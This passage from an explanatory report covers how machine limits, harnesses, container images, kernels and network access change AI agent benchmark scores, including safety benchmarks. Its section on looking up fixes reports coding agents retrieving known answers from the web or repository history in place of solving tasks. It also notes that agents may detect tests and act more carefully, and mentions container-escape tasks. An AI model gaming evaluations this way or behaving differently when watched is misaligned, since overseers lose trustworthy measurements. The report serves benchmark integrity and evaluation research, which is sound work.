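A *p*-value of 0.40 means that if the ceiling had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time. Raising the ceiling to as much as three times the stated resources prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

When the limit was raised from three times the stated resources to no limit at all, errors fell by 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

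In the task *bn-fit-modify*, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are sound, but only the second works under a tight limit.

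The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose programming problems need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each at several memory levels. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline.

Anthropic saw effects in the same direction on several of its own models, though the effects varied in size. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models, but Buchanan and colleagues' results offer a rough check. The team helped to repair 28 Terminal-Bench tasks and then ran agents from several companies on the old and new versions. In three of these tasks, the repair changed only the time or memory allowed, and average pass rates rose by 1.7, 3.3 and 11.7 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their settings.

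### Time limits

Time limits can affect scores more than memory limits do. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts across the full task set, including the repaired tasks, had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code harness.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's harness, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. When Buchanan and colleagues made the limits up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in ability between the harnesses was therefore due to speed.

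In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar effect in the system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at the standard time limits. With four-hour limits and repaired tasks, its score rose to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because Anthropic changed the limits and the tasks together, readers can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the extra time.

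A time limit also makes the speed of the model server part of the test. If each reply takes longer, the agent completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its service slows when it is busy, but it has not measured this formally. The batch-invariant setting for open-weight models could cause the same problem, since it slows the server. A team that turns it on to make the model's output repeatable should check that its agents still have enough time.

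### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmark authors specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a ceiling for every task. To choose the ceiling, they should run the benchmark at both levels and check that the scores differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the stated resources passed this test and removed about two thirds of the infrastructure errors. The right multiple will vary between benchmarks, so authors should publish the one they use.

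This test is easier to pass with less data. If authors run a benchmark only once at each setting, chance could hide a real difference of several points. They should therefore also report how large a difference their runs could have detected.

For tasks whose resources were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised the limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This rule avoids repeated runs with many agents, and anyone can check it by running the reference solution. But it guarantees only that one known solution will fit, and an agent may find another that needs more memory. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that eight of the 89 original tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

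Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks released in August 2026, followed Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose settings that would not affect the final results. Segato ran the calibration experiments. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, explains the change: agents had failed some tasks in the previous version because "the budget did not cover it", even though they could do the work.

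Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Even this limit does not affect all models equally, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The developers treat a change in the agent's resources as a reason to rerun every affected task, because the old and new scores are not comparable.

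### The case for tight limits

Generous limits remove a constraint that exists in real use, where people pay for computing time and memory. Under an eight-hour limit, an agent that needs seven hours gets the same score as one that does the same job in ten minutes, even though the faster agent is more useful.

Terminal-Bench's developers once defended tight limits themselves. Their *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compared an agent with a student who may do better in an exam if given more time. They had just removed the top entry, from OpenBlock Labs, because it allowed 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, and the entry had extra time on 75 of the 80. The company resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place, so the extra time had not decided its rank. The dispute was about giving one competitor more time than the others, which a uniform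 eight-hour limit does not do.

Anthropic considers tests of efficiency and tests with ample resources equally legitimate, as long as the settings are reported with the score. One set of runs can also serve both purposes if authors set generous limits and publish the time, memory and cost of each attempt. Readers who care about speed can then count how many attempts succeeded within, say, ten minutes. This only approximates a real ten-minute test, because agents may work differently when they know they have less time. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has told agents their time limit.

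The cost to small teams is a stronger objection. With five attempts at each of 66 tasks, an eight-hour limit allows up to 2,640 hours of container time, compared with 27.5 hours under a five-minute limit. Most attempts finish early, but a slow agent can run up model charges for hours. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists costs for a full run from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. Publishing a cheaper subset is one way to help small teams. For version 3.0, Harbor offers subsets that need no graphics processor or at most one container per task.

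A high memory ceiling ties up far less of a machine's capacity than a long time limit, because it doesn't reserve any memory. Zheng and colleagues calculate that reserving an agent's peak memory throughout a run wastes more than 90% of the reserved memory, and that a 128 GB machine could then hold only 32 to 64 agents. The same machine can hold more agents if each has a low guaranteed amount of memory and a high ceiling. A small team therefore has little reason to set a low memory ceiling, but may reasonably choose a shorter time limit if it reports how many attempts ran out of time.

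### Describing the machine

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, has much stricter reporting rules than most agent benchmarks. MLPerf's submission rules, as they stood in May 2024, require a file describing each computer. It must name:

- the number and model of the processors, and their cores;
- the amount of memory, and the type and amount of storage;
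- the network connections;
- the number, model and memory of the accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips;
- the cooling;
- the operating system and other software, with versions.

Submitters can leave clock speeds and processor caches out of the system description, but they must provide instructions for replicating the performance results. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* sets out a folder layout in which each system has one folder for both its description and its results.

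MLPerf needs this detail because it measures the computer itself. An agent benchmark could adopt most of the list, but the fields describe a whole machine, so it would have to add each container's guaranteed memory, its memory ceiling and the time limit for a task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much agents can speed up programs, reports much of the information needed about both the machine and the task limits. It names the host's processor model and memory, and states that tasks get four or eight cores, 4 to 32 GiB of memory and eight hours.

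The system may not enforce a stated limit. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, records a memory limit of 8 GiB for its containers but discloses that their memory use can exceed it. If someone repeated the test with an enforced 8 GiB limit, containers that kept running in the original might fail.

The size of the host is also a poor guide to what the tasks need. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports a host with 64 GiB of memory but acknowledges that nobody recorded each container's peak memory use, so a reader with a 16 GiB machine can't tell whether it would be enough.

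For the invented task above, a useful record could list in a few lines four cores of a named processor, 2 GB of guaranteed memory, an enforced memory ceiling of 6 GB, an eight-hour time limit, and 16 containers at a time on a 64 GB host. It would also give the highest memory use observed, 3 GB, and the number of attempts that the system killed or that ran out of time.

### Limits on safety benchmarks

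Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a safety benchmark that varies only the machine's limits and keeps the model, harness and tasks the same. Some safety benchmarks state their limits. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures how often coding agents succeed at harmful tasks, gives each container one processor core, 0.5 GB of memory and 600 seconds. It also stops each of its two grading programs, one for the task and one for the harm, after 60 seconds. Its tasks may be light enough that these limits make no difference, but only a run with higher limits could confirm that.

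Tight limits would probably make many models look safer than they are. If the operating-system kernel kills an agent early in *leak-wages*, the agent passes the grading script, just like one that can't log in. In a test of whether an agent can carry out an attack, a crash counts as a failed attack. Tight limits could also make a model look less safe when the safe step comes last, for example if an agent has to delete a temporary copy of a password file and is killed before doing so.

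Safety benchmarks therefore need a rule for interrupted attempts. *Accelerate Bench* excludes attempts that an outside service or the infrastructure interrupted, but scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. A safety score would be clearer if attempts that ended at a memory or time limit were reported separately, because they may give little evidence of what the model would have done next. Repeating those attempts with three times the memory or time could then show how many end in harm.

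## Fixing the software: harness, container image and operating-system kernel

Two runs can have the same memory and time limits but use different software. The harness is ordinary code, so publishing its exact version is enough to fix it. Container images are harder to fix because people often publish only the build instructions, which can produce a different image a year later. The operating-system kernel comes with the host machine and is not part of the image.

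### Four configurations, one set of questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the harness can change a safety score. The idea came after government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results. According to Gringras's earlier account of the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the institutes traced the difference to how their harnesses read the answers and how many tokens they allowed.

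Gringras pre-registered the study, which means filing the hypotheses and main analyses publicly before collecting data, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the results. The 2,617 questions came from four sources:

- BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. Often the right answer is that the passage doesn't say.
- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test checks whether the model sides with a user who has just stated an opinion.
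- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, check that a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that merely sound harmful.

Six models answered every question in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model received only the question. In the ReAct configuration, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the critic configuration, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could then revise it once. In the map-reduce configuration, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

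This produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were there because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered all 2,000 sycophancy requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras could remove those responses because the saved records showed which model had replied.

The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct configuration and the change, in percentage points, in the other three.

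| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

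The average effects of ReAct and the critic both fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The averages hide larger effects on individual models and benchmarks. With map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of choosing the biased answer on BBQ rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between these two models was therefore 38 points with direct questions and about 2 points with map-reduce.

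### The missing answer options

Much of the drop in scores under map-reduce came from changes to the questions. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, and when a model split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras logged 150 of these splits, each into three sub-questions. The options were present in 75 of the original prompts, but in at most five of the prompts for any one of the three sub-questions. The final call included the options again, but it combined answers that the model had written without them.

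To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. DeepSeek went from 162 to 101 and back up to 141. Llama 4 went from 158 to 143 and stayed there. The missing options therefore seem to account for most of the loss in Claude Opus 4.6, part of it in DeepSeek and two other models, and none in Llama 4. The restored prompts also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them was not quite the only change.

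Extra calls alone did not cause the loss. In a separate experiment, three calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. On multiple-choice items, this gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same number as asking directly.

The same experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same items. Safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of five models in the multiple-choice version, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the open-ended one. Part of the difference may come from grading, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. Whatever the cause, a harness that silently converts multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones can move a score by up to 20 points and change which model ranks first.

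### Instructions inside the harness

A harness also contains prompts that its users may never see, such as the critic's instructions. Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied only the strength of the instruction to look for bias. A mild instruction changed accuracy on BBQ by less than four points in each of the six models. An aggressive one lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2.

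The main experiment suggests how this happens. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions whose passage did not contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose passage did. A model told to look for bias may answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contains the answer. Two teams could both truthfully describe their harness as "a model with a critic" and get different scores because they worded one prompt differently.

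Small technical settings can have a similar effect. Gringras had planned to allow 2,048 tokens per answer in the three wrapped configurations, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 everywhere. Gemini was affected most. The harness couldn't read 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers when they came through the reseller OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% through Google's own services, and it counted unreadable answers as wrong. Without Gemini, the average effect of ReAct shrank from 0.8 points to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

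An error in the code that extracts answers had earlier produced a false 48-point gap on a control test. The scores looked normal, and Gringras found the error only by reading the raw answers alongside the scores.

One limit of the study is that Gringras built the harness mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. Each configuration was also a single implementation with its own prompts, so another team's critic or map-reduce might behave differently. Finally, the test items were short questions. The study did not measure longer tasks, such as an agent working for an hour in a simulated office, where the harness has many more chances to affect the outcome.

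### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of capability rather than safety, shows how large the effect can be on long tasks. It puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

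ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, because the model did not have to keep redoing that work.

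Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points higher than its score on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which kind of harness is fair. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then ran the model with its own settings and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both have a point, because the Standard harness measures how different models perform under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer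 to what a paying customer can get from one of them.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the harnesses differed. The order of the leading models also depends on the harness. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard set-up, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list of results, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The 97.72% figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only these two harnesses.

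The Standard harness makes results easier for outsiders to check, because the model's notes are ordinary text and a transcript can include everything that passed from one move to the next. Outsiders can't read reasoning kept in a provider's hidden format, and another team can use it only while the provider supports it. A safety benchmark for hosted models could report both scores, each labelled with its harness, and treat the Standard score as the one others can examine.

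A commit hash is an easy way to fix the harness because it identifies one exact state of a code repository. A version label can later point to different code, as it did for the agent loop in the SWE-bench case that Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe. If the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code are all in the repository, the hash covers them too. The transcript should also contain every prompt the model received, including those for sub-questions and critics, because the final score would not have revealed that the answer options were missing.

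### From recipe to digest

The container image supplies the other software that the harness and the tasks need, such as a programming language, libraries and a web server. Docker, the best-known container software, builds an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. A short Dockerfile might contain instructions to start from an existing Python image, install two packages, copy in the task's files and set the program to run. Docker carries out the instructions in order, and each adds a layer, which is a set of changes to the files. Docker identifies each layer by a cryptographic hash of its contents and metadata, and the image as a whole has a digest.

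Most recipes don't specify an exact version of everything in the image, so the same recipe can produce different images on different days. An instruction to start from "python:3.11-slim" relies on a tag that can later be moved to a different image, and an instruction to install the package Flask without giving a version fetches the newest one on the day of the build.

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) reports that two builds of the same three-line recipe produced different digests, beginning 44c6fb81 and e391a774. Solarin then named the starting image by its digest, specified Flask 3.0.0 and had Docker give the files a fixed date. Both builds of the new recipe had digests beginning 50d70b92.

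People who only want to run the benchmark can download the finished image by its digest instead of building it. They will receive either the exact contents that the digest identifies or an error. They run into difficulty if the image is no longer available and only its build instructions remain.

### Rebuilding images after two years

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, tested whether Docker images can be rebuilt from their recipes. They took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and reran each one less than two years later with its original recipe, source code and settings. Only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image, and none of the new images had the same hash as the original.

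The hashes alone exaggerate the problem. An image's hash covers the dates on its files, and none of these projects had used Docker's setting for fixing them, so the hashes would have differed even if the software had been identical. Malka and colleagues therefore also compared the packages inside 1,096 pairs of old and new images:

| What matched in the whole image | Number of images | Share |
|---|---|---|
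| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
| The same packages with the same major version (3.x.x) | 406 | 37% |
| The same packages with the same minor version (3.1.x) | 271 | 25% |
| The same packages in identical versions | 70 | 6% |

In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Many of these changes were small, and a benchmark might well give the same score after them. But one changed library can break a grading script, and someone who rebuilds the image can't know in advance whether the score will change.

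The finished images were disappearing as well. The build records gave the published location of 3,620 images, but 2,079 of those were no longer available. If a benchmark publishes an image's digest but doesn't preserve the image, readers may know exactly which image was used but be unable to download it.

Better recipes help somewhat. Docker's official images, which specialists maintain, did better than the rest, with 106 of 121 recipes from October 2023 (88%) still working. Across the larger sample, though, Malka and colleagues found that following the usual advice, such as naming exact package versions, explained little of why some images aged better than others. Recipes depend on many outside files, and a version number in one line does not fix the files that other lines fetch. The sample came from software projects of all kinds rather than from benchmarks, which may do better or worse.

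Solarin removed the effect of time by building each image twice with the same tools. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub projects that had at least five stars and had changed a recipe in 2024. The automated process could build a recipe from only 1,123 of them (56%). Of these, 30 gave the same digest both times, and another 209 did so once Solarin had fixed the dates. The other 884 (78.7%) still differed.

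The differences were often trivial. System logs had changed in 43% of the reports that Solarin examined, and caches or small databases that software creates for its own use had changed in 37%. Neither is likely to affect a benchmark score. But comparing digests can't distinguish a changed log file from a changed grading script, so for about four in five of these projects, it won't show whether somebody built the published image from the published recipe. An auditor would have to compare the files.

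Benchmark authors should therefore archive the finished image as well as the recipe. The image lets others run exactly what the authors ran, while the recipe shows what the image contains and lets people correct or extend it, which is difficult with the image alone. Registries, the services that distribute images, routinely delete them, so at least one copy belongs in a long-term archive. Storage is a real cost for a benchmark like OpenAgentSafety, which has hundreds of task images, but layers shared between images need to be stored only once.

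### Building with Nix

Functional package managers, mainly Nix and Guix, make the recipe more dependable. A Nix recipe has to declare everything that goes into a build, including the source code and its hash. Nix turns the recipe into a build plan, and *Lila* (2026) explains that each plan has its own cryptographic hash. The build then runs in a closed environment that contains only the declared inputs, so if the recipe omits a library, the build can't use a copy that happens to be on the machine.

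Nix stores a build's result in a folder whose name comes from a hash of the build's inputs, so two people can confirm before building that they are about to build the same thing. A container image's digest doesn't allow this check because it exists only once the build has finished.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested this in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* by rebuilding 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of Nix's public package collection, taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built. Between 69% and 91% in each snapshot were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and this share tended to rise over the years. About 15% of the mismatches occurred because the software had recorded its build date.

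These figures are not directly comparable with those for Docker. A package is much smaller than an image, which may contain hundreds of packages, and volunteers maintain Nix's collection as a whole, whereas the Docker sample came from thousands of unrelated projects. Nix makes rebuilding far more reliable, but it also needs an archive. The Nix test took source code and build tools from the project's own store of saved files rather than from the original websites, and Malka and colleagues leave open how much of the collection anyone could rebuild without that store.

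Nix can also produce ordinary container images, so people who run a benchmark would not have to install Nix itself. Task authors, however, would have to learn its language and write recipes for any tools the collection lacks. That effort makes most sense for a benchmark whose authors expect to revise it for years, while an archived image is probably enough for a set of tasks that will not change.

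### Files that arrive during the run

An image digest covers the files that exist when the container starts. Many agent tasks download more files later, for example when the agent installs a package or the grading script fetches a testing tool.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran into this problem even though its developers had built every task's image in advance and fixed which one to use. By May 2026 they had found nine tasks in which something outside the image had changed. They repaired these in version 2.1, along with 19 others that had different faults, such as the tight memory limits described earlier.

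The repairs raised the scores of most of the agents the developers compared. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%, but this figure covers all 28 repairs, so it doesn't show how much the nine changed downloads had lowered its score. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable.

A broken download, like a tight memory limit, can make models look safer on a safety benchmark. If a task tests whether an agent will install a program that spies on a colleague, every agent passes once the program can no longer be downloaded.

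Authors can prevent much of this by putting every file a task needs into the image, including packages an agent is likely to use, and by restricting network access. They can also run each task's reference solution on a schedule, since a solution that used to pass and now fails is a sign that something outside has changed. Terminal-Bench added "continuous validation" in version 2.1.

### The operating-system kernel

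When a program in a container opens a file, starts a process or sends data, the host's operating-system kernel carries out the operation. The container therefore inherits that kernel's version, settings, optional features and bugs. A host update can change all of these between two runs of the same image.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on a single host, which they fixed and recorded. They rented a bare-metal server (a physical machine with no virtual machine in between) from the hosting company Hetzner and ran every test on it with the same Linux distribution and operating-system kernel, 6.8.0-100-generic. They also fixed the versions of the software kits that control the sandboxes and used each product's default settings.

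Their records show that the reported version of the operating-system kernel depends on the type of sandbox, so the description should include that type as well. The product that uses ordinary containers reported 6.8.0-100-generic, the same version as the host. The three products based on virtual machines reported other versions, such as 6.1.158, because a virtual machine starts its own kernel. The fifth, gVisor, reported "4.19.0-gvisor" because it places a program that imitates a kernel between the container and the real kernel.

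These differences matter little for a task like *leak-wages*, but they can change the result when an agent tries to break out of its container or gain administrator rights, because such attacks often exploit a particular bug. If the original team's host has that bug and a second team's host has been patched, the same model may succeed on the first and fail on the second. The second team could then wrongly conclude that the model is less dangerous than reported. Tasks that trace other processes, load drivers or start containers inside containers can also fail on a host that doesn't allow these operations.

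For tasks like these, authors can put the whole environment into a virtual machine and publish its disk image, which includes the operating-system kernel. For other tasks, they need only record the kernel version reported inside the sandbox and the one on the host, which takes two short commands.

### Containers on a Mac

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS does not have, so Docker on a Mac runs them inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers use the virtual machine's kernel, whose version depends on the Docker software and not on the version of macOS. Someone who records only "MacBook, macOS" has left out the kernel that the benchmark used.

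The virtual machine also has its own share of the Mac's memory and processor cores, which may be well below the laptop's specifications. Newer Macs use different machine instructions from most servers. An image is usually built for one type of processor, so these Macs must either translate the instructions as the image runs, which is slower, or use a separate image with a different digest.

In *Behind Python*, Licona-Luque, Bosques-Palomo and colleagues (2026) measured how fast five classic AI algorithms run in six programming languages on a MacBook with an M1 Pro processor. They decided against containers because they wanted to know how the languages perform on the Mac itself. Docker would have run the programs in a Linux virtual machine, with different system libraries and compilers and some added delay.

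They instead made the work repeatable by using the same pseudo-random number generator in every program, so all six languages received identical inputs. They also avoided functions such as logarithms and square roots, whose results can differ slightly between languages. Each program printed a whole-number summary of its output, and the summaries matched in all six languages. Someone using another computer can compare these numbers to confirm that it did the same work, though the times will differ.

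A safety benchmark usually has the opposite priorities. It measures what the agent did rather than how many milliseconds it took, and its tasks need an office's worth of files and websites that would be hard to install by hand on every host. The delay from a virtual machine then matters less than having the same files everywhere, provided that slower commands don't push attempts past their time limit.

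## Isolating the run: network access, hidden answers and tools that send data out

Two teams can start the same image on the same kind of machine and still get different results if the agent can reach the internet, which containers allow by default. A sandbox should keep the agent from harming anyone outside it and keep anything outside the run from changing the result. Some sandboxes do only the first. For example, a sandbox that blocks the internet but keeps the previous attempt's files protects people outside, but the next agent may find the answers in those files.

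### Files, network, credentials and resets

The agent should see the files its task needs, but not the reference solution or the results of earlier attempts. If the image also holds the grading script, as OpenAgentSafety's images do, the harness has to keep the agent from reading it during the attempt.

A harness can block the sandbox's network access, leave it open, or route traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to approved addresses. If the model is hosted, something has to connect to its provider. When the harness does this from outside the sandbox, the container with the task's files needs no network connection. If a coding agent runs inside the container, the proxy has to allow one address, the provider's.

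Passwords and keys in the sandbox should work only there, like the login for the local ownCloud in *leak-wages*. An agent with a real key could spend money or change real data, and the key could end up in a published transcript. The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles GitHub logins through a proxy so the credentials never enter the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

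Each attempt should also start from a fresh copy of everything. If an agent uploads the wages file and the harness doesn't empty ownCloud afterwards, the grading script will find the file again after the next attempt and mark that agent unsafe even if it uploaded nothing. Coding agents also leave traces. Claude Code, for example, keeps its session transcripts on the machine as plain text for 30 days by default, so an agent that shares a home folder with earlier attempts could read their transcripts.

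### Looking up the fix

Programming benchmarks often use real bugs that developers have since fixed, so the answers are usually public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports how often agents look them up. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor used a second AI agent to review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a relative of SWE-bench Verified, by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting. The reviewing agent saw each problem and transcript but not whether the attempt had passed.

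It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the fix on the public web. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history of code changes, because the image included changes made after the bug.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again with both sources closed. The harness replaced the history with a single entry before the agent started and restored the original only for scoring. A proxy blocked every connection except those to approved package registries, where programmers download libraries. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

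A model may look up an answer it doesn't need. If 63% of the successes came from lookups, those lookups accounted for about 55 points of the original score, yet the score fell by only 14 points. The model apparently didn't need to look up the answer for roughly three quarters of those bugs.

Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. That effect was probably small, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, though newer models may rely on documentation more. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

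The restrictions changed the order of models as well. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 came out ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and behind it in the strict one:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
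| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. Private code keeps answers off the web but prevents outsiders from re-running the test. However, Cursor's own model had the largest drop in the SWE-bench Pro comparison, an unflattering result for the company to publish. The 63% figure is less certain than the drops in score because it depends on an AI reviewer's judgement, and Jain gives no error rate for it.

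SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the history in their images, but Cursor was using older copies. An image pinned by its digest keeps any leak it contains, so authors who find a leak have to publish a corrected image under a new digest and say which scores came from the old image.

An agent can also infer from small details that an answer exists. One task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the image, but the image was built after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that the problem was already solved and went looking for the solution. On a safety benchmark, an agent could notice from similar details that the task is a test, and may then behave more carefully than it would in real use.

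### Why an open network prevents a later repeat

A container digest does not fix what is on the internet. A page that an agent read in March may have changed or disappeared by September, and a search engine may rank results differently. Benchmark answers also accumulate online. One agent in Cursor's study found a copy of SWE-bench on the web that included the hidden tests and the correct fix.

Publishing raw results makes this worse, because the transcripts contain worked solutions that the next agent can find. A second team could then get a higher score than the first with the same model, image and machine. Blocking the network solves that problem for existing models, but not for later models whose training data included the published transcripts.

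A benchmark's description should state which routes to the answers are closed. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), which tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions, does this precisely. In one session, for example, a reviewer says that exports from part of a program must carry a certain marker. In a later session, the agent must write code that passes only if it reproduces the marker exactly, and the task does not repeat the marker.

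Singh states that the agents' containers exclude the benchmark's own repository, the hidden tests, the reference solutions and the records of each task sequence, but adds "we do not claim network isolation". The agent therefore couldn't open an answer file on disk, but it may have had web access. Web access matters less here than on SWE-bench because the benchmark generates the hidden strings at random, so they appear on no web page unless somebody has posted the benchmark's files.

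Singh also ran agents without memory of the earlier sessions, which works as a check on leaks. These agents passed 21 of 180 attempts (12%), while agents with one of three memory systems passed between 82 and 97. Leaks and lucky guesses together can therefore explain only a small part of the scores with memory. The check can't separate leaks from tasks that were solvable without the hidden information, but other benchmarks could easily copy it by withholding whatever the agent is supposed to need.

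### Tests that reached real people

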